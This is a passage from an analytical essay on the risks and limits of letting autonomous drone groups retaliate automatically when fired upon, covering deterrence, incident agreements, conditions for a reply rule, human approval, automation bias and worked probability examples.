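Restraint can also be risky, because opponents may keep shooting down a state's drones if it never responds. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2019, thought calling off the strike was a serious mistake. Automatic retaliation would make a response more certain. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat can become more credible when the person making it gives up the chance to back down, and an automatic reply rule removes that chance while it is switched on.

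The two hopeful arguments about drones are hard to reconcile, however. Uncrewed aircraft can calm a crisis because a government can ignore their loss, but an automatic reply rule deters people only by ensuring that the loss has consequences.

Whether an automatic reply would deter anyone depends on who knows about it. The farmer probably doesn't, unless the army has warned the villagers. A conscript at the border post may know only what his officers tell him. The neighbouring government is the most likely to be deterred, because it can read an announcement and order its police not to shoot. But it could instead order them to fire a missile from several kilometres away or to jam the drones.

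The neighbour would also have to take the announcement on trust, since the rule may be little more than a checkbox in the software, as Altmann and Sauer point out. The players in RAND's game have the same problem, because an opponent can't see the setting that is supposed to impress it. An army could demonstrate the rule on empty vehicles, but people might still doubt that it would let the drones kill a policeman. Actual retaliation would be more convincing, but the rule was meant to prevent that kind of incident.

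Someone who believes the threat also needs to know that he will be safe if he obeys it. In the earlier example, almost four in ten reports of gunfire led to a person who hadn't shot the drone down. If villagers see the drones kill people who never fired, holding fire will seem to offer little protection, and some may shoot first. The threat also can't deter accidents, and someone who wants the drones to kill villagers may even welcome the rule.

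The deterrent effect of automatic retaliation should be compared with that of drones that need human approval, rather than drones that never respond. A rifleman who expects an operator to order a strike within two minutes already has a reason not to shoot, so automatic retaliation adds only the deterrence that comes from a faster and more certain reply. That could matter to a gunman who can disappear in 20 seconds, but it matters much less to a government, which can't disappear and knows that the other side can retaliate the next day.

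RAND concluded from its game that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. This may be because an attacker who might kill soldiers has to expect the soldiers' government to respond.

Drones could also cause more incidents, even if each one is less dangerous. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons make starting a fight less politically risky because fewer soldiers are put in danger, which makes low-intensity conflicts between equally matched opponents more likely. In the simple model, ten incidents a year at m = 0.5 produce 20 engagements on average, the same number as two incidents at m = 0.9. If an army sends drones where it would never have sent a patrol, the extra incidents could cancel out the benefit of calmer reactions.

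Deterrence is most plausible along a clearly marked line between two disciplined armies, where civilians stay away and both governments have announced what their drones will do. Many of the people who might fire a gun around the orchard would not know about the rule or would not be firing at a drone.

### Agreements about incidents

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after a series of dangerous encounters between their navies. It forbids ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies also met regularly to discuss incidents.

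Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026). It would create a forum in which countries share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing US–Chinese talks about incidents at sea. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which he considers a start towards shared norms.

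Such a forum could help before a clash if the two armies told each other that their drones might retaliate and what would make them do so. It would not help in the 40 or 50 seconds between the policeman's shot and the bomb, but afterwards it could help the ministers establish that software had chosen to bomb him.

Some rules could help even if only one side followed them. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about encounters between US and Chinese uncrewed craft. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the experts who took part wanted Washington to lead on safety rules even if China didn't agree. The simple model supports this approach, because lowering either side's tendency to reply shortens the whole chain.

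Altmann and Sauer consider a stricter agreement that would limit or even prevent encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. They doubt any state with such weapons would accept the resulting loss of military capability, and favour a ban on autonomous weapons instead.

Neighbours can also agree to reduce the number of shots. In 1996, India and China agreed not to open fire, or to hunt with guns, within two kilometres of the line that separates their forces. In June 2020, their soldiers fought there with clubs and stones, and 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died, but neither side reported using firearms and no war followed. A similar agreement around the orchard would cover the farmer shooting at crows as well as the policeman firing his rifle. Any shot would then be more suspicious, though the drones would still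 have to identify who fired it.

The United States and China now have a channel for AI incidents, which Washington announced on 25 September 2026 after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. It is unclear whether the channel covers clashes between autonomous weapons. If it does, it could help the two governments explain an accident to each other, but it would not help other countries with a disputed border.

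A direct line between the two local commanders would be quicker than a call between capitals. The officer on the drones' side could tell the border post that the first bomb was a mistake and ask its men to stop shooting, though she would also need a working link to the drones to stop them.

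## What limits would such a rule need, and what would they cost?

A reply rule would need at least eight conditions, all of which must be met at the moment of the attack. Software can easily check some of them, such as whether the drones are inside a permitted area, but the conditions that protect the farmer and the policeman need human judgement. With these limits, many real shooters would escape and some drones would be lost. The limits would also remove much of the speed that makes automatic retaliation attractive, although drones that can keep a suspect in view need that speed much less.

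### Eight conditions

The rule could read: attack only if every condition below holds, and treat "can't tell" as "no".

| Condition | What software can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shot at a drone | Sound, flash, the lost drone's last messages | Whether the shooter was aiming at the drone |
| The group has found the shooter | His position, the margin of error, any break in the track | Whether he is still the same man after a break |
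| He is a lawful target | Some uniforms, coded radio replies | Which side he is on and why he fired |
| He is still a threat | Where the rifle points, how he moves | Whether he is leaving, giving up or changing position |
| The harm to others is acceptable | People in view, the size of the blast | Who may be indoors, and how much harm the attack is worth |
| The attack is inside the permitted area and time | Position and clock | Where to set the limits beforehand |
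| The group has not reached its force limit | Bombs already dropped | What counts as one incident |
| Nobody has recalled the group | Messages received | What silence means |

The group would have to check all eight again just before releasing a bomb, because the man could drop his rifle or a child could run into the orchard while the drone was on its way.

Software can easily apply the last three conditions because a person has already made the difficult choices. The area limit might prevent the reply rule from applying in the orchard at all. In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest that countries could agree to keep autonomous systems out of places where their territorial claims overlap. They expect such agreements to be hard to reach because a government may fear that keeping its forces out would weaken its claim.

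Sometimes the surroundings make judgement almost unnecessary. Work's CNAS paper describes CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo. There were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Those conditions don't hold on a road, which civilian vehicles such as school buses also use.

The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements themselves. Anyone who shares that view would reject the reply rule even if the software got every row of the table right. In a report for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) contrast the ICRC's view with the view that an army may use any mix of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful.

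Each added condition also lets some real attackers escape. Suppose that when a condition is met, the software recognises this 95% of the time (an invented figure). If its errors are independent, it will find all eight conditions met in only about 66% of the cases in which the rule should allow an attack (0.95⁸), so about a third of the shooters the rule was written for would escape.

The list of conditions protects the farmer less than its length suggests. He did shoot at the drone, the group has found him, and he may be aiming at another one. If nobody else is nearby, only the condition about lawful targets would prevent an attack on him. If the software wrongly judges him a lawful target 20% of the time, and correctly recognises that each of the other seven conditions is met 95% of the time, the drones attack about 14% of such farmers (0.2 × 0.95⁷).

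A rule could also meet every legal condition and still permit something that most soldiers would refuse to do. When Scharre was a soldier in Afghanistan, a little girl circled his team's position, apparently to report it to Taliban fighters, and the team did not shoot her. According to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre believes a robot programmed to follow the rules of war would have fired at her. He asked how anyone could write down beforehand the difference between what is legal and what is right. An operator who has to approve each attack can refuse a legal but wrong one without having that difference written down.

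### Writing the rules into software

Ronald Arkin, who argued that a robot can risk holding its fire, tried to build software that would make it do so. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, and he and colleagues at Georgia Tech later built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed.

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It first compares the system's certainty about the target with a threshold someone has set for the mission. It then checks a list of prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking anything near a cultural landmark. If none applies, it checks for an order that requires the attack, and blocks the attack if there isn't one. Finally, it compares weapons and firing positions to find the combination that would do the least harm around the target, and cancels the attack if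 even that harm would outweigh the target's military importance. When it blocks an attack, it reports the reason.

Requiring a positive order is a useful safeguard because the robot holds its fire unless someone has given it a reason to shoot. A reply rule would weaken this safeguard by giving the robot a standing reason to shoot whenever someone had shot at the group.

Arkin's team built the prototype in simulation. A simulation can show that the logic blocks a forbidden attack when it has the right facts, but not that a drone's camera would supply those facts. The researchers called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of their work. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Department of Defense would ever use the system.

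Don Brutzman and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California limit what a robot decides by defining its mission as a series of goals, such as searching an area or following a boat. They specify what comes next if the robot succeeds, fails or runs into a constraint. The number of possible paths is limited, so people can check them before the mission and require human permission before any step that might kill someone. The team has tested this mainly in simulated naval missions. The method can show that no path leads to an attack without permission, but if one step is "confirm that the man is hostile", it doesn't make that confirmation more accurate.

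Contractors in DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which began in 2024, are developing benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Such a benchmark might show that a drone group fit for use on the open sea is unfit for use in a village. No public result seems to show that any system is ready to choose human targets, and a good score in invented scenarios would leave some doubt about how a system would perform in real ones.

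### Four designs for the six drones

An army that wanted its drones to react to the loss of drone 3 could choose among at least four designs.

| Design | Main benefit | Likely error | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw and report | A false alarm kills nobody | The drones leave the road unwatched because of a harmless bang | They keep withdrawing and deliver their recordings later |
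| Track and ask | The suspect stays in view while a person decides | The drones follow the wrong man and the operator approves | They keep following within set limits but don't attack |
| Intercept incoming weapons only, under human supervision | The drones can stop a missile within seconds | They hit a friendly aircraft or drop debris on the village | They stop intercepting and try to evade |
| Pursue and attack | The drones may hit a shooter before he disappears | They kill a farmer, a policeman or a bystander | They keep attacking, or stop and lose a main advantage |

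Withdrawing is safest for everyone on the ground, unless someone there depends on the drones. It also preserves evidence, because the five intact drones can bring back recordings of the shot. Tracking leaves more options, but it can frighten the man or lead the drones to the border. They therefore need to follow from a distance and turn back at a fixed line.

Interception has the longest record. US warships have long defended themselves against missiles this way, according to the Hoover Institution. But six small drones probably carry nothing that could stop a missile, and no interception system would protect them from a bullet, so the design suits larger drones with more expensive equipment.

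The rule would also have to limit interception to the missile itself. Altmann and Sauer observe that systems that automatically target the source of incoming fire blur the line between defense and offense. If the group destroys a missile and then flies on to attack the launcher, it has switched to pursuit and is likely to harm people.

If "nobody has recalled the group" means only that no recall has arrived, a pursuing group whose communications are jammed will go on attacking because nobody can reach it. An army could instead require the operator to renew her permission every 30 seconds, so that jamming would stop the attack. That would be much safer, but it would remove one of the main reasons for wanting the rule, which was to let the group keep fighting while jammed.

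### Firing only when fired upon

Scharre has proposed a rule for encounters between autonomous systems. They should fire only if fired on, and any reply should be limited, proportionate and directed only at the attacker. In their CNAS report, he and Horowitz call this a "shoot-second posture". If every country adopted it and said so publicly, no machine would fire first, and the result could be stable. Countries can't inspect each other's software, but they could see whether the drones behaved as promised.

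The proposal depends on drones recognising an attack correctly. Suppose two drone groups meet along a border 500 times, and in each encounter each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking something harmless for an attack. The chance of at least one mistaken retaliation across all the encounters is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A limit on retaliation would matter most in that case, because the other side might then be able to tolerate the mistake without striking back.

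Countries may also have reasons to break such a rule. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. The existing rules for stopping merchant ships required submarines to surface, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A drone group that can fire only after being fired on may lose a drone before it can respond, and some commanders won't accept that. The defence website War on the Rocks reports from scenario exercises that measures meant to build confidence between states may not work in a full-blown crisis. Scharre also expects his rules to collapse in a war, but he means them for tense encounters short of one.

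In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, Scharre (2024) argues that countries should ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because an algorithm would struggle to tell a combatant with a rifle from a farmer protecting his land. His proposals are compatible if the retaliation is against a drone or a missile, but together they rule out pursuing a gunman.

### What does waiting cost?

The strongest practical case for pursuing and attacking is that the shooter will otherwise get away. If he runs at 4 metres a second and the drones lose sight of him, the area he could be in is

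π × (4 × t)²

square metres after t seconds. That is about 5,000 square metres after 10 seconds and 45,000 after 30, so tripling the delay makes the search area nine times as large. Walls would reduce it, and any error in the shooter's first position would increase it.

If there is one other person in every 5,000 square metres, the drones have two people to choose between after 10 seconds and ten after 30. Without other information, the drones' chance of picking the right man would fall from one in two to one in ten.

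Work's CNAS paper describes a US Navy missile that used the same geometry, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s. It could search the whole area its target might have reached at full speed since the launch. Such a search makes more sense on an ocean with few ships than in a village. Work reports that Pentagon leaders never fielded the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as its search area or flight time grew. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

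The search area grows like this only if the drones lose the man. While they are tracking him, they can locate him to within a few metres, however long the operator takes. Suppose they have a 1% chance of losing him each second. They would still be tracking him in 95% of cases after 5 seconds and 74% after 30. If an automatic attack takes 5 seconds and one that needs the operator's approval takes 30, the automatic attack would reach 21 more shooters in every 100.

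Now suppose several drones watch him from different sides, which cuts the chance of losing him to 0.1% a second. They are still tracking him in 99.5% of cases after 5 seconds and 97% after 30, so an automatic attack reaches only two or three more attackers in every 100 than one that waits for approval. These rates are invented, and tracking in an orchard may well be worse. But they show that better tracking can prevent most of the escapes caused by the delay, while a person still chooses whom to attack. Much of the argument from speed therefore supports automatic tracking rather than automatic attack.

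In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, supports autonomous weapons, opposes a ban, and thinks the side that completes its attacks faster has a significant advantage. But Deptula also gives a reason to wait, pointing out that uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over an area longer than crewed ones, which lets them take all the time they need to be sure before using lethal force.

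Tracking does not help in every case. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in 10 seconds, and tracking it more accurately won't save the drone it is about to hit. If a person needs more than 10 seconds to decide, the group has to intercept the missile automatically or lose the drone.

Waiting is also riskier while a shooter is still firing. If he fires once every 5 seconds and each shot has a 5% chance of bringing down a drone, he has about a 26% chance of destroying at least one more in 30 seconds. The drones can avoid much of this risk by leaving, since at 15 metres a second they could be 450 metres further away by then. Soldiers pinned down in a ditch can't leave, and 30 seconds may be too long for them. But one of them may be able to approve a strike without going through the distant operator.

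Jamming is the hardest case because the drones may be able to keep the man in view but have no way to reach the operator. One of them could fly back until its radio worked and send the operator the pictures while the others kept watch, but this might take minutes. If the man escapes in that time, the army has lost its chance by waiting for human approval, and he may shoot down another drone the next day.

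### Limits on the designation and the reply

A hostile designation should expire, and the software should treat the man as unidentified again, if the drones lose sight of him for more than a few seconds or he does nothing threatening for perhaps a minute. In the example above, a guess is no better than a coin toss after he has been out of sight for 10 seconds. The anti-ship missile could respond to growing uncertainty by searching more widely, but drones beside a village should end the hunt. However, a gunman who learned the time limit could wait behind a wall until it passed.

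The group should not pass the designation to other groups. It can report what it observed, such as a man with a rifle at a certain place at 6:10, but another group should not treat him as an enemy based on that report alone. About 48% of designations were wrong in the earlier example, and a second group that accepted a wrong one without checking would send more drones after the wrong man. Sharing would also increase the number of replies to a single shot, which can greatly lengthen a clash in the escalation model. The drawback of not sharing is that a gunman who moves into another group's area is not treated as an enemy there until that group designates him itself.

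The drones should retaliate at most once per incident, and only the operator should be able to declare an incident over. Otherwise every return shot would count as a new incident and permit another bomb. In the clash at the border post, drone 2 would have had to withdraw instead of bombing the post. The limit would not save the policeman. If the first bomb missed a real attacker, the drones would also have to leave him for someone else to deal with.

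The drones should also log what their sensors detected, how the software evaluated each of the eight conditions, and who switched on the rule. They should copy these logs to one another, because a drone's own records may be lost if it crashes. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac argue that respect for the law requires people to be able to foresee a weapon's effects, limit them, and trace them back to those responsible. Logs help with tracing. They wouldn't save the farmer, but investigators could use them to find out whether the same error would kill someone else. Logging has fewer drawbacks than the other limits, although an enemy who recovered a drone and read its log might learn how the rule worked.

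### Would the operator just say yes?

Human approval offers little protection if the operator approves whatever the software suggests. The tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily is called automation bias. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that this bias is strongest in the same conditions that make autonomy militarily necessary. An operator who is tired, under pressure and watching five drones is more likely to approve a suggestion without checking it.

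The operator's attentiveness could make a large difference. In the earlier example, 52 of every 100 designations were right and 48 were wrong. An attentive operator might do as well as the better identity check, which passed about 47 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. If she habitually approves 98% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, she authorises 51 correct attacks and about 43 wrong ones. That is hardly better than letting the drones attack by themselves, and it takes longer.

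People don't always accept a machine's choice of target. In the Swarm Forge trial, commanders rejected the white pickups that the drones flagged as possible targets. But this was a test, and a parked pickup is easier to recognise as civilian than a farmer with a rifle.

An army could also measure the habit by slipping recorded cases with known wrong targets into an operator's training and counting how many she approves. If she approves most of them, her approval is not working as a safeguard. The screen could help by showing gaps in the software's information, such as a break in the track, and by requiring her to describe what the man is doing now before she can approve anything. These steps take time, which is acceptable while the drones are still tracking him but much less so when someone is shooting at soldiers.

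Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that close control of each machine will become impractical as robots gain autonomy. They would have a commander set the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and let the machines act within them, as many armies already do with human subordinates. This could work well for regrouping or choosing a route. It suits retaliation less well, because a sergeant ordered to watch a road understands without being told that killing the neighbour's policeman would defeat the purpose, and a machine might not. Hepworth and colleagues find that machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts.

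Removing operators who approve by habit could still remove a safeguard, though a supporter of automatic retaliation might disagree. Even a careless operator may notice that the man on the screen is wearing her own army's uniform. Removing an operator who never refused would lose nothing, but an army can instead retrain or replace her, or give her fewer drones to watch.

### Would the limits make the drones easy prey?

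An enemy who knows that the drones withdraw when shot at can drive them off the road by firing once. If he knows that they need human approval before retaliating, he can block it by jamming the communications link.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the drones protect. Suppose each of the 52 enemies in the example would go on to destroy one more drone, and automatic attacks always stopped them. The reply rule would then save 52 drones but cause wrongful attacks on 48 people, nearly one person for every drone saved. An army can reduce its losses with less harm by flying drones higher, keeping spares ready and sending a replacement by another route.

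If the drones are guarding a patrol, the 52 losses could lead to soldiers' deaths, and the comparison is much less one-sided. Work also warns in his CNAS paper that requiring real-time human supervision in every case could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. A commander whose drones may not fire might shell the orchard with mortars, which could kill more villagers than one small bomb. He would at least have to give the order himself, and he could first check the drones' pictures to see who was there.
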